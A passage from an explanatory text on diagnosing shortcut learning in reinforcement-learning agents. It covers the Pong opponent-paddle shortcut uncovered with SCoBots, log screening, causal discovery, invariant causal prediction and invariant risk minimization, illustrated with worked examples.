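Slots can still be good enough for control. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) trained STICA, an agent that learns its slots from scratch while it learns to act. It averaged 12.38 points over eight navigation tasks, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3, a leading agent that does not separate objects. STICA also estimates the probability that each slot contains a "causal" object. Nishimoto and Matsubara use "causal" to mean that the network's outputs depend on its inputs, not in the sense used in causal inference. A high estimate for the goal object shows that training led the network to draw on that slot, but the experiment of moving the object is still needed.

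For now, an investigator should use the game or simulator state if there is one, and a detector if there isn't. Slots are mainly useful when nobody knows which objects to name.

### How SCoBots turn objects into a decision tree

In the work that uncovered the Pong shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues built agents whose reasoning people can inspect. They call them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A bottleneck here is a stage at which all information has to pass through a set of quantities that people understand. The agents are built in four steps:

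1. An extractor turns the last frames into a list of objects. Each entry contains the object's class, its current and previous position, its size, its colour and, where available, its orientation. Delfosse and colleagues took this information from *OCAtari* instead of training a detector.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from the list, such as the speed of an object or the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects.
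3. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from these relations. It trains with PPO, the same algorithm as the CoinRun agents, for 20 million frames.
4. An algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which means that it fits a tree to imitate the network's choices.

The policy has the form s → Ω → Γ → a, where s is the recent frames, Ω the objects, Γ the relations and a the action. A person can follow the tree from its root to an action, reading each condition on the way. In the game Skiing, for example, one path leads to "right" when the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is greater than 15 pixels.

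The relations in the second step matter because each branch of such a tree compares a single number with a threshold. A tree needs many comparisons to determine whether the ball or the paddle is higher from their heights alone, but only one if it is given the vertical distance between them. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree-based agents did worse in six of nine games. Agents that kept the neural network did noticeably worse only in Seaquest, since a network can compute the differences itself.

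Despite these constraints, the SCoBots did about as well as pixel-based agents, or better, in all nine games. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, they averaged 17.2 without any human guidance, while the pixel-based agents averaged 16.4. Someone looking only at these scores would have had no reason to suspect that either kind of agent relied on a shortcut.

### What the tree revealed in Pong

In the Pong state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree chose its action based on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They concluded that the agent was largely ignoring the ball, so they looked more closely at the opponent and discovered that its paddle follows the ball.

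They then measured how closely the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were correlated, recording both every tenth frame while a random policy played for 100,000 frames. The Pearson coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits the data, was 99.6%. The Spearman coefficient, which compares rank orders, was 99.5%. Kendall's coefficient, which depends on how often the two heights change in the same direction between pairs of moments, was 96.4%. Ignoring ties, this means they change in the same direction in about 98% of pairs.

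By a rough calculation, the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height accurately enough for the agent to play well. A paddle in Pong can move through 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. With a correlation of 0.996, the best linear prediction from the opponent's paddle has a typical error of 45 × √(1 − 0.996²), or about 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an error of this size will seldom make it miss.

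The correlation may be weaker when a trained agent plays. To win a point, the agent has to get the ball past the opponent, so the ball and the opponent must be at different heights at that moment. But by then the ball is at the far side of the screen, where the agent doesn't have to return it. The agent can therefore keep relying on the shortcut even though the correlation fails at those moments.

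Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent uses the opponent's paddle as a guide because it is more reliable than the ball, which flickers on the screen. This is plausible for agents that play from pixels, but less convincing for SCoBots, which get their objects from the game's memory, because *OCAtari* was designed to keep track of objects while they blink. An experiment with a ball that never flickers could show whether the explanation is right.

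Importance maps, a common way of explaining pixel-based agents, did not reveal the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. For agents playing Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing, yet the same kinds of agent failed when the opponent was invisible. The maps don't show what a network does with the information it is sensitive to, whereas a condition on the distance between two paddles is specific enough to test.

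### Noisy objects

*OCAtari* extracts objects nearly perfectly, so Delfosse and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn from a less reliable extractor. They made the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. They based these values on the performance of an existing object-discovery method. The agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo, where they did noticeably worse.

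The result is encouraging for training but is limited evidence about diagnosis. The noisy agents used neural networks, not decision trees, so the test doesn't show whether a tree distilled from noisy objects would still expose a shortcut. Real detectors also make systematic errors. One might reliably find the large paddles but often lose the small, fast ball. Training on its output would then favor relying on the opponent's paddle, so the extractor itself would cause the shortcut it was meant to help detect. Even random noise reduces the advantage of tracking the ball directly, because a 3-pixel error in the ball's measured height is not much smaller than the 4-pixel error of inferring it from the opponent.

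### Where an object list can mislead

The tree describes a policy trained on objects from the start, so it doesn't explain a pixel-based policy that someone has already trained and wants to check. The object-based and pixel-based agents may have learned the same shortcut in Pong, since both failed when the opponent wasn't visible, but that evidence comes from altering the game, not from the tree.

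One could instead fit a tree to recordings of the pixel-based policy, using the objects in each frame to predict its actions. But if the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always level, a tree that uses either will imitate the policy about equally well, and chance variation in the data may determine which one it uses. The same problem applies in principle to SCoBots, because VIPER also fits its tree to a network's choices in states where the two heights match. The tree's conditions may therefore not describe how the network chooses its actions, which is why the tests with a hidden opponent were necessary.

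Dividing the scene up wrongly can also hide the feature that the policy uses. In the maze experiments with coloured lines and gems, many agents seemed to respond to the green channel of the image. A list with the entries "yellow gem" and "red line" has no variable for the green channel, whereas a list with separate red, green and blue values does.

Representations learned without labels are particularly prone to mixing correlated properties together. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of foot length and body height, which a network may encode as a single "size". They trained 4,260 models meant to give each property its own variable, many of them on images in which two properties were correlated, such as an object's size and the angle of view. The training methods failed to separate the correlated properties.

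The models mix correlated properties because they assume that their internal variables are independent. If one variable stood for foot length and another for height, the model would assign too high a probability to tall people with tiny feet. The data contain few such people, so a model that mixes the two properties fits better. Träuble and colleagues could undo the mixing with a small number of labels, or by training on pairs of images that differed in only some properties. Their models encode a whole image in one vector and do not use slots, but the same problem can affect any method that learns its variables from data suspected of containing a spurious correlation. The data give such a method the least reason to separate strongly correlated objects, which are the ones an investigator most needs to tell apart.

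Even with the right objects, the choice of coordinates affects how well a policy performs. When Derstroff and colleagues gave a transformer positions relative to the player instead of the corner of the screen, its score across the 13 Atari games rose from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human level. In a game of tag, it made 22.4 catches with positions relative to the player, but only 1.4 with positions relative to a fixed landmark. But relative positions complicate an intervention, because moving the player changes the entry for every other object. Similarly, moving either of two paddles changes the distance between them. An experimenter should therefore move an object in the scene and recompute the list, since editing a single entry may produce a list that describes an impossible scene.

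Finally, listing objects does not break the correlation between them. The SCoBots received the ball's position as a separate, nearly perfect input and still learned to follow the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents that could play without relying on the opponent by removing it from their inputs, or by adding a reward for keeping their own paddle near the ball's height. Moving the ball and letting the game continue is not enough to separate the ball from the opponent's paddle, because the paddle will soon follow it. An experimenter has to control the opponent's paddle as well, or find data in which it does not follow the ball.

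## Finding suspect objects in recorded play

An investigator who has a list of the objects in each frame can search recorded play for objects that a policy might confuse. The search needs no new simulations and can cover every pair, including pairs nobody suspected. It is good at finding objects that could stand in for each other, but much worse at showing which one the policy uses.

### Screening the logs

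The log should have one row per frame, with the properties of every object and the action that the policy took. The screening has three steps:

1. Correlate every property with every other. The twelve numbers that describe Pong make 66 pairs. It is worth including earlier values too, because an object that follows another lags behind it. For things that are simply present or absent, such as a coin, count how often one appears without the other.
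2. Flag each pair in which one property could replace the other. As in the earlier calculation for Pong, the typical error of predicting one from the other, σ√(1 − ρ²), has to be small enough for the task (σ is the property's standard deviation and ρ the correlation). In Pong, a correlation of 0.95 would give an error of 14 pixels, so a policy that relied on the substitute would often miss. A correlation of 0.99 would give about 6 pixels, and it would usually hit.
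3. For each flagged pair, test whether the action still depends on one property given the other. One way is to fit a simple model that predicts the action from the ball and the policy's own paddle, then add the opponent's paddle and see whether the predictions improve on new frames. The investigator then repeats the test with the ball and the opponent swapped.

If adding the opponent helps and adding the ball does not, the policy probably follows the opponent. The third step works well for objects that are often apart, but it is impossible for the coin and the end wall in CoinRun's training levels and nearly impossible in Pong.

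### Two heights that are almost identical

Suppose a policy moves its paddle towards the height h = w·b + (1 − w)·e, where b is the ball's height, e is the height of the opponent's paddle, and w is the weight on the ball. A policy with w = 1 follows the ball, and one with w = 0 follows the opponent's paddle. The table shows how three such policies move in four invented frames, with heights in pixels from the bottom of the screen.

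| Ball | Opponent | Own paddle | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41 | 60 | down | down | down |
| 72 | 70 | 50 | up | up | up |
| 95 | 97 | 90 | up | up | up |
| 110 | 108 | 109 | up | stay | down |

The policies differ only in the last frame, where their own paddle is between the ball and the opponent. A little randomness in the policy's actions would hide even that difference.

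If b and e were always equal, h would equal b for every w, and an investigator could not determine w from any amount of data. When b and e are merely close, the investigator can estimate w but needs far more data. In a linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two inputs multiplies the variance of their estimated weights by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is about 125 at the correlation of 0.996 that Delfosse and colleagues measured in Pong. For the same precision, the investigator would need about 125 times as many independent frames as for two uncorrelated objects, and successive frames of a game are far from independent.

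Many of the frames in which the two heights differ also come at the end of a point, when the policy may behave differently than it does during a rally.

Errors in measuring objects' positions can make the test identify the wrong object. Suppose a policy follows only the ball and receives its exact height, while the investigator's detector has a typical error of 3 pixels. The opponent's height differs from the ball's by a typical 4 pixels, independently of the detector's error. The best estimate of the ball's true height then puts a weight of (1/9)/(1/9 + 1/16) = 0.64 on the measured ball and 0.36 on the opponent, so the policy's actions will seem to depend partly on the opponent.

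### What causal discovery adds

Causal discovery extends the third step from one pair to all the variables in the log. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) describes the most common type of algorithm, which starts with a graph that connects every variable to every other, removes connections between variables that are independent given some of the rest, and then applies rules to decide the direction of the remaining connections. In a CoinRun log with some misplaced coins, this algorithm could remove the connection between coin and jump because the two are independent given the wall.

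The results depend on assumptions. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists four standard ones:

- Variables that the true graph separates are independent in the data (the causal Markov condition).
- Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from a coincidence (faithfulness).
- The data include all common causes of the variables.
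- The graph has no cycles.

Even if all four hold and the data are unlimited, many algorithms recover only a class of graphs that imply the same independences. For example, "ball → opponent → action" and "ball ← opponent → action" both imply that the ball and the action are independent given the opponent, so independence tests cannot distinguish them.

Time order helps determine which way the arrows in a causal graph point. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that researchers can include earlier values as separate variables and rule out arrows that point backward in time. For example, an action cannot influence the frame that the policy saw before choosing it. The ball's position also helps predict where the opponent will move next, whereas the opponent's position adds little to a prediction of the ball's path unless the two are about to collide. An investigator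 can learn from this that the opponent follows the ball, which explains why their heights are correlated but not which height the policy uses.

Faithfulness fails when one object's position is an exact function of another's, and these are the cases that matter most here. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example that carries over to Pong. Suppose the true graph is ball → opponent → action, so the policy follows the opponent, and the opponent's height is an exact function of the ball's. The action is then independent of the ball given the opponent, as the graph implies. But it is also independent of the opponent given the ball, because the ball's height determines the opponent's. The PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, would remove both objects' connections to the action, so the action would seem to depend on neither.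 If the two heights were always equal, the algorithm would produce the same graph for a policy that followed only the ball.

The heights in Pong are not exactly equal, but with limited data a test can easily miss the small dependence that remains. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that such near-deterministic relations are to be expected among nearly indistinguishable variables. According to *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021), whose method also uses interventions, only interventional data can identify a variable that its causes completely determine.

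### Common causes missing from the log

A common cause that is missing from the log leads to a different error. If an object list for CoinRun leaves out the wall, the coin and the jump will be correlated, but the data will contain nothing that explains the correlation, and PC may draw an arrow from coin to jump. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that unobserved common causes can produce such false connections, and uses an algorithm called FCI (Fast Causal Inference) for that reason. FCI allows for hidden common causes and marks the connections that one might explain. An ambiguous mark between coin and jump would give an investigator a reason to look for something missing from the list. FCI is much slower than PC, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026).

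Hidden common causes also distort estimates of actions' effects from logs. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a strong Pong agent that could see the whole screen, then masked the opponent and the score in the recordings. The agent tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was in a corner and couldn't return it, so shots to the centre look better in the masked recordings than they are.

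Two standard learners trained on the masked recordings failed to learn an effective policy. A third, which played the masked game itself, also failed, which suggests the missing information was a problem even without the misleading recordings. Li and colleagues had more success with a learner that assumes the worst outcome compatible with the data whenever the recorded agent took a different action. It consistently beat the standard learner in twelve Atari games with hidden common causes.

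*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) derives conditions under which logs are enough to predict the effect of an action. The log must contain everything that influenced both the policy's choice and the outcome. Hidden physical properties, such as an object's mass, don't by themselves prevent prediction if the policy had no information about them beyond what is in the log. The policy must also sometimes take each action of interest in the situation in question, because if it always makes the same choice there, a log of any length provides no evidence about the alternatives.

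### How COMET recovered the rules of Pong

Screening can reveal that two objects move together, but not the rule that makes them do so. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, tried to recover such rules from a game's memory with a method called COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool). It works as follows:

1. Someone plays the game, and the program records the screen, the memory and the actions at every step. For their tests, the team used a single game played by a human, which lasted about 8,000 steps.
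2. An extractor lists the objects in each frame. The team used the one from *OCAtari*.
3. Symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, matches each object property to a value in memory. It might find, for example, that the ball's height equals a certain value minus 14.
4. The same kind of search looks for a rule by which each of these values changes, and for the conditions under which it does. If the ball's height increases at each step by a second value, that value must be the ball's vertical speed, and it joins the list of values to explain. The search continues until every value on the list has a rule.
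5. A language model (GPT-4o) labels the values with their likely meaning.

In Pong and in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, the memory values that COMET matched to objects agreed with published annotations. Dillies and colleagues checked other values by changing them and watching the screen. For instance, when they set the ball's horizontal speed to zero, the ball moved straight up or down.

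But COMET inferred the wrong rule for the opponent in Pong. The opponent is programmed to move down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. COMET inferred that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. The search selected this formula because it fits the vast majority of steps and is simpler than the true rule.

A similar error occurred in Freeway. Some cars move by −1 at each update, and COMET took this number from a memory value that stays at −1 until the game is over. The formula predicted the cars' positions correctly, but when the team changed the memory value, the cars' speed stayed the same.

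Dillies and colleagues propose two remedies for the error in Pong. One is to let COMET change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's movement changes directly. The timing of the check matters because an opponent that follows the ball will soon respond to the new speed under either rule. A more decisive test would start with the ball below the opponent and moving up. The false rule predicts that the opponent will move up, while the true rule predicts that it will move down.

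They also suggest having a language model choose the most sensible rule. This may work for Pong, which many texts describe, but it would be less reliable in an unfamiliar simulator, and the model's choice would still need checking.

COMET describes the game, not the policy. Even a perfect description would show only that the opponent moves in response to the ball, and therefore that the ball is the intended object. Applying the same regression to a policy's actions would not show whether the policy uses the ball's height or the opponent's, because "move up if the ball is higher" and "move up if the opponent is higher" are equally simple.

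### Correlations that a policy creates itself

The opponent's movement in Pong is part of the game, but policy confounding, as in the T-shaped maze, comes from a policy's own habits. Suau and colleagues define it by comparing two quantities. Let Φ be the part of the state that a policy uses. The policy confounds Φ if, for some action a,

R^π(Φ, a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward when the policy π reaches Φ by its own route. The right side considers every state that shares the value Φ, including states the policy never visits.

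*Breaking Habits* illustrates this with a corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts at location 2, must fetch a key from the beginning of the corridor, and earns a reward of 1 if it then opens the door at the far end. It observes its location and whether it has the key. A trained agent always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, so it can ignore whether it has the key and go right. If someone places it at location 6 without the key, it tries the door and earns nothing.

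In a log of the trained agent's play, every frame from location 3 onwards includes the key, so the third screening step has no frames without the key to use from that point on. The coin and the wall presented the same problem, but in the corridor it comes from how the agent plays and not from a restriction set by the designers. A well-trained policy's own play is therefore a poor place to look for the objects it relies on.

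Experiments by Suau and colleagues show the problem developing during training. They trained agents in three small mazes and regularly tested them in altered versions that forced them off their usual routes. Agents trained with PPO at first scored better in both the original and altered mazes, but their scores in the altered mazes fell as they settled on one route.

Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, kept doing well in both. In the T-shaped maze, agents that stored 100,000 past steps kept succeeding in the altered version, but those that stored only the latest 10,000 got worse. Logs from early in training may therefore be more informative than logs of the finished policy.

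Random actions can also broaden the data. In the T-shaped maze, PPO agents kept their ability to cope with the ice if random actions replaced 20% of their own during training. The same noise was not enough in the task with the key and the door, which may be because the agent still rarely reached some locations without the key. In the corridor in *Breaking Habits*, suppose the agent heads for a key at location 0, but 20% of its moves are replaced by a random move left or right. By a rough calculation, it will reach location 6 without the key in fewer than one in 6,000 episodes.

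An investigator can collect more varied frames by recording a random policy, then feeding those frames to the trained policy and noting which action it would have taken in each. If the trained policy has a memory, it needs the whole sequence of frames. Because a random policy may never reach the later parts of a game, the investigator can let the trained policy play up to some point before switching to random actions.

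Random play removes only the correlations that the policy creates. Others remain, such as the correlation of over 99% found in random play of Pong. Comparing a log of random play with a log from a trained policy is still useful, because if two properties are correlated only in the trained policy's log, the policy's behavior probably causes the correlation. Invariant prediction extends this kind of comparison.

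### World models that predict well for the wrong reasons

A world model is a network that learns to predict what happens next from past observations and actions. If it also learned which objects influence which, an investigator could identify the causes by inspecting the model or running experiments inside it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes object-centric models, which divide the state into objects, from causal models, which aim to capture how interventions change that state.

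Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, trained a model to predict each object's next state, with a penalty for every connection between objects. They tested it on a version of Pong with altered dynamics, such as a ball that slows down in the middle, and compared it with an ordinary transformer without the penalty. The two models' prediction errors were almost the same, at 8.60 and 8.83, but SPARTAN's graph of connections differed from the true graph in 1.51 connections on average, and the transformer's in 6.37.

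SPARTAN correctly found that the ball influences the paddles, whereas the transformer's graph showed the score influencing the ball. When Lei and colleagues removed objects that did not influence the one being predicted, the transformer's error in Pong changed by 1,140% on average. Good predictions on ordinary play are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the right causes.

Lei and colleagues trained SPARTAN with object outlines, recordings from several regimes with different dynamics, and a label for each recording's regime, none of which ordinary logs provide. They also make no theoretical claim that the method will find the true graph.

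Several newer models are called "causal" in a looser sense. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train a model to fill in objects hidden from it. The model correctly answered 68.81% of questions about what would have happened in videos of colliding objects if something had been different, compared with 47.68% for the same model trained without hiding objects. Nam and colleagues say they do not claim to identify causes. Hiding an object from a network changes nothing in the scene, and in Pong it could even encourage the shortcut, because the opponent's paddle is an excellent guide to where a hidden ball is.

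*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, which presents a different method also called COMET, likewise cautions that its "causality scores" are learned weights for each object's relevance, not measured causal effects. Nishimoto and Matsubara found that a similar mechanism substantially improved their agent's scores, but this improvement does not show that the weights reflect causal effects.

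Successful agents can have surprisingly poor world models. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained five agents that learn a world model and a policy together. They then froze each world model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
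|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When Lu and colleagues let an outside policy play Pong inside the frozen models, balls disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, and some bounces off the paddles were impossible. These errors hadn't shown up under the agents' own policies, which produced sequences that looked consistent. The Pong results come from one training run per agent, but the pattern extends to other games. For each of the four agents tested, the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of the 26 Atari games.

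One possible explanation is that the world model only has to be accurate near the current policy's behavior, because new experience keeps correcting it. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the world models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER was less affected, but Simulus did not get worse and STORM showed no consistent trend, so the explanation is at best partial.

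Training the models to reproduce the ball more accurately raised policy scores by 6 to 12 points in four of the five models, though all scores remained far from 21. A policy trained in a model that sometimes loses the ball would have some reason to watch the opponent instead, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether this happened. Moving the ball in the game itself is a more reliable way to test how a policy responds than moving it in the agent's own model, where the ball may vanish or bounce off nothing.

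## Comparing data regimes: invariant prediction and its limits

A single log of play may not show which of two correlated objects matters, but two logs can if the objects appear together more often in one than in the other. The literature on invariance calls data regimes like these "environments". Invariant prediction looks for variables whose relation to an outcome is the same in every environment. In CoinRun, touching the coin brings a reward wherever the coin is, but how often reaching the wall brings one depends on how often the coin is there.

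The method relies on the fact that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when other variables change, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. A set of variables that leaves out a cause, or contains only a stand-in for it, may predict well in one regime and badly in another.

### Testing every subset

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property into an algorithm, invariant causal prediction:

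1. List the variables that might cause the outcome and form every subset of them, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the outcome has the same distribution in every regime, given the variables in the subset. Reject the subset if the regimes differ significantly, for example at the 5% level.
3. Return the variables that all the remaining subsets share.

For a numerical outcome, a quick version of the test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each regime. For a yes-or-no outcome, comparing rates across regimes is enough.

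The third step limits false positives by keeping only the variables that appear in every subset the test did not reject. The true set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test at the 5% level rejects it at most 5% of the time. When it is not rejected, the result can contain only true causes. The method therefore returns a false cause at most 5% of the time, however many subsets it tests. It can easily miss true causes, though, and with only one regime it returns nothing, because no comparison can rule out the empty subset.

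Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of system and found that invariant causal prediction kept its error rate to the intended 5%. Every other method they tried had an error rate of 40% or more in some systems. Invariant causal prediction did less well at finding the complete set of causes. It did best in 23 of the 100 systems, while LiNGAM, a method that exploits noise that is not normally distributed, did best in 54.

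### The coin, the wall and the reward

In an invented example, an agent reaches the wall in 80% of levels and gets a reward only if the coin is there. The coin is at the wall in 90% of levels in the first regime and 60% in the second, and the other levels have no coin. The outcome is whether the agent gets a reward, and the candidate causes are whether it is at the wall and whether it is at the coin. The table shows the probability of a reward given each subset of these causes.

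| Variables in the subset | First regime | Second regime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.48 | Rejected |
| At wall | 0.9 at the wall, 0 elsewhere | 0.6 at the wall, 0 elsewhere | Rejected |
| At coin | 1 at the coin, 0 elsewhere | 1 at the coin, 0 elsewhere | Kept |
| Both | 1 at the coin, 0 elsewhere | 1 at the coin, 0 elsewhere | Kept |

The two subsets that survive share only the coin, so the method returns the coin.

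If the coin were at the wall in every level of both regimes, the agent would get a reward in 80% of levels in each. All four subsets would pass, including the empty one, so the answer would be empty. If the agent reached the wall less often in the second regime, the method would reject the empty subset, but the wall alone and the coin alone would both pass. They share no variable, so the answer would still be empty. The regimes therefore have to differ in how often the coin is at the wall.

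The regimes also have to differ enough. By a rough calculation, an investigator needs about 60 levels from each regime for an 80% chance of rejecting the empty subset at the 5% significance level. If the coin were at the wall in 90% of levels in one regime and 88% in the other, the same test would need about 12,600 from each.

### The same test with the policy's action

The method can also be used to look for the causes of a policy's behavior. Suppose the outcome is whether the agent jumps in the last frame of a level, and its policy responds only to the wall. The agent jumps with probability 0.9 at the wall and 0.2 elsewhere. It is at the wall in 80% of last frames in both regimes, so it jumps in 76% of them in both. The empty subset therefore passes, and the method returns nothing, although the wall is the true cause.

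This happens because the regimes differ only in the coin, which the policy ignores. The test still lets the investigator conclude, with the usual 5% risk of error, that the coin does not fully explain the jumps. When the agent is not at the coin, the policy jumps with probability 0.40 in the first regime and 0.63 in the second, where the agent is more often at a wall without a coin. The method therefore rejects the subset containing only the coin. The rejected subsets are worth examining along with the final answer.

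To identify the wall, the investigator needs a regime that changes how often the agent reaches it. A third regime might keep the coin at the wall in 90% of levels, as in the first, but shorten the time limit so that the agent reaches the wall in only 50%. The probabilities of a jump are then as follows.

| Variables in the subset | First regime | Second regime | Third regime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
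| None | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| At coin | 0.90 at the coin, 0.40 elsewhere | 0.90 at the coin, 0.63 elsewhere | 0.90 at the coin, 0.26 elsewhere | Rejected |
| At wall | 0.90 at the wall, 0.20 elsewhere | 0.90 at the wall, 0.20 elsewhere | 0.90 at the wall, 0.20 elsewhere | Kept |
| Both | Same as for the wall | Same as for the wall | Same as for the wall | Kept |

The method now returns the wall. With the reward as the outcome, it still returns the coin from the same three regimes. This difference is a reason to suspect goal misgeneralization, because both answers would be the coin for a policy that responded only to the coin.

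Shortening the time limit in the second regime, instead of adding a third, would leave the answer empty again. The agent would reach the wall in 50% of that regime's levels, and the coin would be there in 60% of those. Away from the coin, the policy would then jump with probability 0.40, exactly as in the first regime, so the coin alone and the wall alone would both pass. This exact cancellation is a coincidence, but a near-cancellation has the same effect when data are limited.

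Changing one variable per regime is safer than changing several. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all the direct causes if, for each candidate variable, there is a regime in which someone sets only that variable, to a value other than its usual average. Fewer regimes are often enough.

### Why a frozen policy suits the method

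Invariant causal prediction depends on two conditions that are hard to guarantee in most fields. Whatever distinguishes the regimes must not act directly on the outcome, and no hidden variable may influence both the outcome and its causes. When Peters and colleagues applied the method to yeast, they compared 160 unmodified samples with strains that each lacked one gene. They met the first condition by leaving out any strain that lacked the gene whose activity they were trying to explain, but they could not be sure that the second condition held.

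A frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, can meet both conditions. The network applies the same rule to its inputs in every regime. The policy's action depends only on those inputs and on the random draw that selects an action from the network's probabilities, and that draw is independent of the game. The investigator does not need to know what differs between the regimes.

This holds only if the log contains everything the network receives. A policy with memory also responds to earlier frames, such as the one with the coloured signal in the T-shaped maze, so the log has to include either the memory or the earlier frames that determined it.

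An object list can also be incomplete. If it left out the wall in the example above, the empty subset and the coin would both fail across the three regimes. The answer would be empty because no subset passed, rather than because too many did. When every subset fails, the list probably lacks something the policy uses, or the policy changed between recordings. In the yeast data, Peters and colleagues made no prediction unless at least one subset fitted reasonably well.

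The regimes must also overlap, because a test can compare behaviour only in situations that occur in more than one of them. If the coin is always 100 steps from the start in one regime and always 20 in the other, no coin position occurs in both, so the coin's position passes the test whatever the policy responds to.

An investigator who has only one log can divide it into regimes by anything that precedes the action, such as the game version. Dividing it by score would be a mistake, since the score depends on what the policy did. Random halves would be valid but useless, because the same correlations would hold in both. The tests also assume independent observations, so it is better to take one frame from each of many episodes than many frames from a few.

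The test for causes of the reward needs an extra precaution, because the agent's policy can make the relation between a candidate cause and the reward differ between regimes. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Invariant Policy Learning*, which studies contextual bandits, a simpler form of reinforcement learning in which an action brings an immediate reward and does not affect later situations. Suppose the candidate cause is the coin's position rather than whether the agent has reached the coin. An agent that always runs to the wall will collect a coin at a given position more often in levels where the wall lies beyond it. If wall positions differ between regimes, the relation between coin position and reward will too, even though the rules of the game are the same. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore use the logged data to test invariance for a policy that relies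 only on the candidate variables.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction is unsuited to pixels. It tests subsets of the input variables, and the number of subsets doubles with every variable. The twelve numbers that describe Pong give 4,096 subsets, but the 28,224 numbers that an Atari agent receives give far more than any computer could test. Even if a computer could test every subset, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* that no subset contains information about just one true variable if every observed number depends on several of them.

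Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn the variables as well. Their training objective, IRM, uses a network Φ that turns an observation into features and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. With R^e as the average error in regime e, the objective is

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ),

subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every regime e.

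The first line minimizes the total error. The second requires that, given the features, no other classifier would do better in any single regime. In the invented example, a feature that detects the wall would violate this requirement, because the best classifier for the first regime would assign a probability of 0.9 to a reward at the wall, and the best classifier for the second regime would assign 0.6.

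Solving this problem exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every regime each time the features change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w = 1.0} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ].

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a single multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether multiplying every prediction by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in regime e. If it would, the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error.

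*Invariant Risk Minimization* tests IRMv1 on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were reversed at random, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training regime and 90% in the other, so it predicted the label better than shape did. In the test regime, it matched in only 10%. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the data, gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given greyscale digits scored 73.0% in the test.

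The colour played the same role as the wall in CoinRun, except that the correlation was imperfect and varied between the training regimes. Without that variation, IRM cannot distinguish a spurious correlation from a stable one. IRM also produces a predictor rather than a list of causes, so it is more suited to training a new system than to finding out which object an existing policy uses.

### Uses in reinforcement learning

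Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) adapted both methods to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard way to describe a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In a family of block MDPs, only the observations differ, and each observation must be enough to determine the underlying state. For instance, a robot that washes dishes faces the same task whatever wallpaper the kitchen has.

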